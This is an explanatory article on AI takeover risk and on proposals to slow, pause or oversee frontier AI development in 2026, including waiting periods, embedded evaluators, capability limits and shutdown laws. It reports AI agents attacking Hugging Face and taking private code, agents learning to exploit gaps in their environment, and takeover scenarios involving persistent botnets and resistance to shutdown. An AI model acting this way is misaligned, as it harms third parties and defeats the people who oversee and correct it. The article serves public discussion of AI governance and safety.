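Christiano thinks there is some risk of an AI takeover even in the next six to 12 months. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. His second lecture covers the advantages AI might have in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, and why shutting it down is harder than it sounds.

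Shutting down an advanced AI could be difficult partly because its users depend on it. The Pentagon took 220 days to remove Claude, even though Claude did nothing to resist. The AI may also be running on computers its developer doesn't control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Switching off the developer's data centre would not clean those computers, and their owners might not know they had been hijacked.

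Before the attack on Hugging Face, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, was already asking governments to act. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast recorded on 29 June, he said that AI development should slow now, or preferably should have slowed earlier. He expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in roughly two to three years, but said it might take 10 to 20.

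Irving thinks the AI companies' safety methods could work, but all the evidence for them comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways. He gave an example from his time at DeepMind, where his team trained a model to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. Developers could correct that mistake and try again, but they might not get a second chance with a superintelligent model.

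Irving described three things governments could do. Any government can strengthen its own defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Governments could also arrange a pause of at least a few months just before a dangerous model is trained, and move staff and computers to safety work. The most ambitious option is a treaty for a longer slowdown in several countries. Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to slow development substantially. He complained, however, that the company heads only wanted to take steps that their rivals would take too.

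Unlike Irving, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently enough to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger.

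Amodei is probably right about experiments, but training inspectors, writing a law and negotiating with China don't require a deceptive model. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two colleagues, had already suggested an international inspectorate and a yearly limit on how fast the most advanced AI could improve. If governments had started work on either when the essay appeared, they would have had three and a half years by the end of November 2026.

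### Who could stop what

Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, coordinating the pace of development among companies in democracies, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI soon did the same.

The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. They would check that the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents and assess how it trained its models. This would help people detect problems, but it would not let the evaluators stop anything. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

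On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he thinks a single company could endanger the public by breaking its voluntary commitments.

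His remedy is legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
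- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable new model could not help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI builds a better one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study each model before it helped to make the next one.

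Covering training and internal use is much better than starting when a model goes on sale, because OpenAI's agents did their damage before any customer could use them. The fifth principle is much less definite. Amodei suggests no thresholds and would leave an agency to set them, so nobody can yet say which models the principle would have stopped.

Anthropic is trying parts of this voluntarily. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also introduced a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to require. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, more than 100 others will follow, and the company has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic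 could end them without breaking a promise.

Anthropic had asked Congress for less in September. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* discusses a leaked draft that would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz thought it a bad sign that Anthropic had opened negotiations with a compromise.

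Amodei now wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which matters because some states have acted first. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). State laws can also have limited effect on what a company does. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping its own separate policy.

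A bill already in Congress would create a stronger power to halt AI development than the leaked draft would. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a sponsor of that bill, publicly asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models "now and in the future". It makes sense to ask this before giving anyone authority to order a shutdown.

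Some politicians think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants to stop self-improving AI and make developers criminally liable for illegal acts by their systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. With a ban, nobody would need to decide how much delay is enough, but somebody would still have to define which systems count as superintelligent before developers built one.

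### A limit on how clever AI may become

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different kind of limit. They wrote for OpenAI that there should be a ceiling on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They want this limit even for a perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

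They suggest measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a text has two words, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time, and better models have lower perplexity.

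Perplexity is attractive as a trigger for safeguards because it changes smoothly and, unlike many tests of ability, does not run out of hard questions. It also has serious limits. Two companies can compare their figures only if they test their models on the same text and count the pieces of text in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models, meaning models before the later stages of training. But OpenAI's agents learned some of their habit of looking for gaps in their environment during later training, which a base model's perplexity would not reveal.

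OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. It does not say who would set the thresholds or what would happen to a developer that ignored them. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea". According to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he had told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train an AI system without a strong case that people would keep control of it. That standard could stop a training run if someone had the authority to judge the developer's case.

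### Britain's compact

Also on 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check their work, and the public benefits.

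The AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It was "highly uncertain" but also believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes both statements.

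The compact's aims cover more of what oversight requires than most other proposals do, but Burnham has not said who could order a developer to stop. He hopes leaders will agree to it at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, the dates given by IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow about eightfold by then. Burnham said the world couldn't wait for the summit. The institute is due to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and developers could adopt those before the summit.

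The table shows how the main proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could stop something | From when | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Only the company; evaluators check and report | Autumn 2026 at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Only the company, with an outside auditor and a board committee | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, for its own new models | Late 2026 | Voluntary experiment |
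| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary | If it becomes law | Bill |
| Amodei's five principles | A regulator | If Congress writes and passes a law | Outline |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Proposal |
| Manchester Compact | Not specified | Agreement intended in November 2027 | Proposal |

Every measure already in operation depends on a company's consent. Only the Frontier Act and Amodei's principles would give someone outside a company the power to stop its work, and neither has a start date.

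### Handoff without a decision

Apollo Research calls the transfer of significant decision-making to AI systems a *handoff*. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo wants developers to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated, so that the government can anticipate a handoff.

A company could hand over control of its research to AI without deciding to. Its AI might first write code for experiments that people designed, then suggest experiments, and later judge the results and recommend what to try next. Suppose it proposes 1,000 experiments in a month and the staff reject two. The company can truthfully say that people approved every experiment it ran, but the AI is choosing the direction of the research.

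Existing figures give little information about this. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems. That percentage doesn't measure how many of the important choices people made, since a researcher might tell Claude exactly what to write or might accept Claude's plan. Reports would be more useful if they separated writing code from choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding whether to train a new model. They should also include how often people change the AI's recommendations, although a low figure could mean either that the recommendations are good or that nobody is checking them.

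Amodei denies that Anthropic wants to hand government over to AI, which he calls "a terrible idea". He distinguishes this from letting AI complete a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. But he thinks that using AI too autonomously to build its successors may make it improve faster than people can control. Anthropic said in November that it didn't expect Claude could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

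Mowshowitz thinks no company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge once superintelligence exists, and that the only reliable way to avoid handing control to it is not to build it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He thinks people could use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep any misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world, though he agrees that the present course would not achieve this.

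### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish two "clocks", one for how long it takes to build a system and another for how long people take to check it. Each developer would also state the largest gap between the two that it would accept. A company could do this almost immediately, without slowing development.

In a hypothetical example, a developer finishes a new model every two months, and a single outside team needs three months to check each one. The team finishes checking the first model three months after it was built, the second four months after and the third five months after, because later models have to wait while the team checks earlier ones. By the end of the first year, the developer has built six models and the team has checked three.

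A second team would eliminate the queue, but each check would still take three months. The developer would therefore finish each model before the check of the previous one was complete, and that previous model might have helped to build the new one. Amodei's 90-day wait would be roughly long enough for a check, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would be far too short.

The clocks would be easy to manipulate. A developer could start the first one late, or make the second look better by asking for a more superficial check. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly anticipate this by requiring figures that somebody else can measure. They would also have developers publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and a superficial check is less likely to produce such changes.

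The paper proposes three stages. The first is publishing two numbers, which doesn't stop a model either. In the second, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop a system, and in the third, a law would make the arrangement permanent. The paper examines fifty older mechanisms of this kind, including referees and trading halts, and finds that almost all of them began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for everyone else. This suggests that starting small can work, but the collection includes only mechanisms that exist today, so it leaves out first steps that led nowhere.

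### Arguments against slowing down

President Trump rejected calls to slow AI two days after Amodei's first essay. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes another September post in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

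An AI developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but it would lose less under a rule that binds them all. OpenAI says it wants shared standards for this reason. That doesn't prove the danger is real, but it explains why a company that believed in the danger would ask for regulation. Relying on the president also has a practical weakness, because he can stop only what he knows about. In July, OpenAI itself needed nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

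Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that no company can slow the others, and that investors are betting on speed. They cite an estimate by The Information that in 11 months Anthropic alone had entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion. Commitments of that size give a company a strong reason to keep its delays short.

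#### Competition with China

Trump has also argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up. Amodei takes that possibility seriously. He says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and he opposes a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might develop advanced AI first.

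His own waiting period could use up much of that lead. If a developer made three major models a year and each 90-day wait stopped all progress, the developer would lose about nine months a year. The real loss should be much smaller, since staff could continue their research with older models. There seems to be no public estimate of how much smaller.

Amodei replies that China should be slowed too. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect American models from theft. These measures would give American developers more time but make China less willing to cooperate on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, which would show whether his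 main objection to a pause is about China or he has other reasons to continue.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have checked each other before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. Software is much easier to hide than a missile, but training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power and electricity, and OpenAI suggested tracking both in a 2023 essay. A slowdown in training might therefore be easier to verify than a promise about what AI does in nuclear command.

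#### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI would also delay the good it could do. Amodei, who thinks AI could help cure most major diseases in five to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people could die because of a one-year slowdown.

Irving answers that people have hardly begun to use the models they have. He calls this a *product overhang*, and thinks that even if developers stopped training new models for ten years, people would still be finding better ways to use the old ones. When Reed asked why this potential wasn't visible in growth statistics, Irving pointed to programming, business analysis and his own experience, which are suggestive but not strong evidence. His answer is also more convincing for office work than for a disease that current models can't help cure. He concedes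 that stronger models would do more, but he would give up that benefit to have more time for safety.

#### Who oversees the overseer

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI safe but doesn't discuss the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also thinks that strict rules for frontier companies would let the companies with the most lawyers write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but one that succeeded would eventually lose the exemption.

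Recent evidence supports Le Pogam's first objection. In August a judge found that the US government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. A government that could also block a company's models could punish the company much more severely and present the punishment as a safety measure.

Anthropic's leaked draft would have partly guarded against abuse of a power to order a stop by requiring the government to persuade a court and produce an independent evaluator's assessment. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a record of who made each decision, who challenged it and what they said, and make a named person answerable for the result. These checks make abuse harder, but they take time. In the Pentagon dispute, the California court took almost four weeks to suspend the government's measures, while OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and took private code within days. A law could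 let an official order a stop of a few days at once and require a court's approval for anything longer. The official could still abuse this power, but could not use it to shut a company down permanently.
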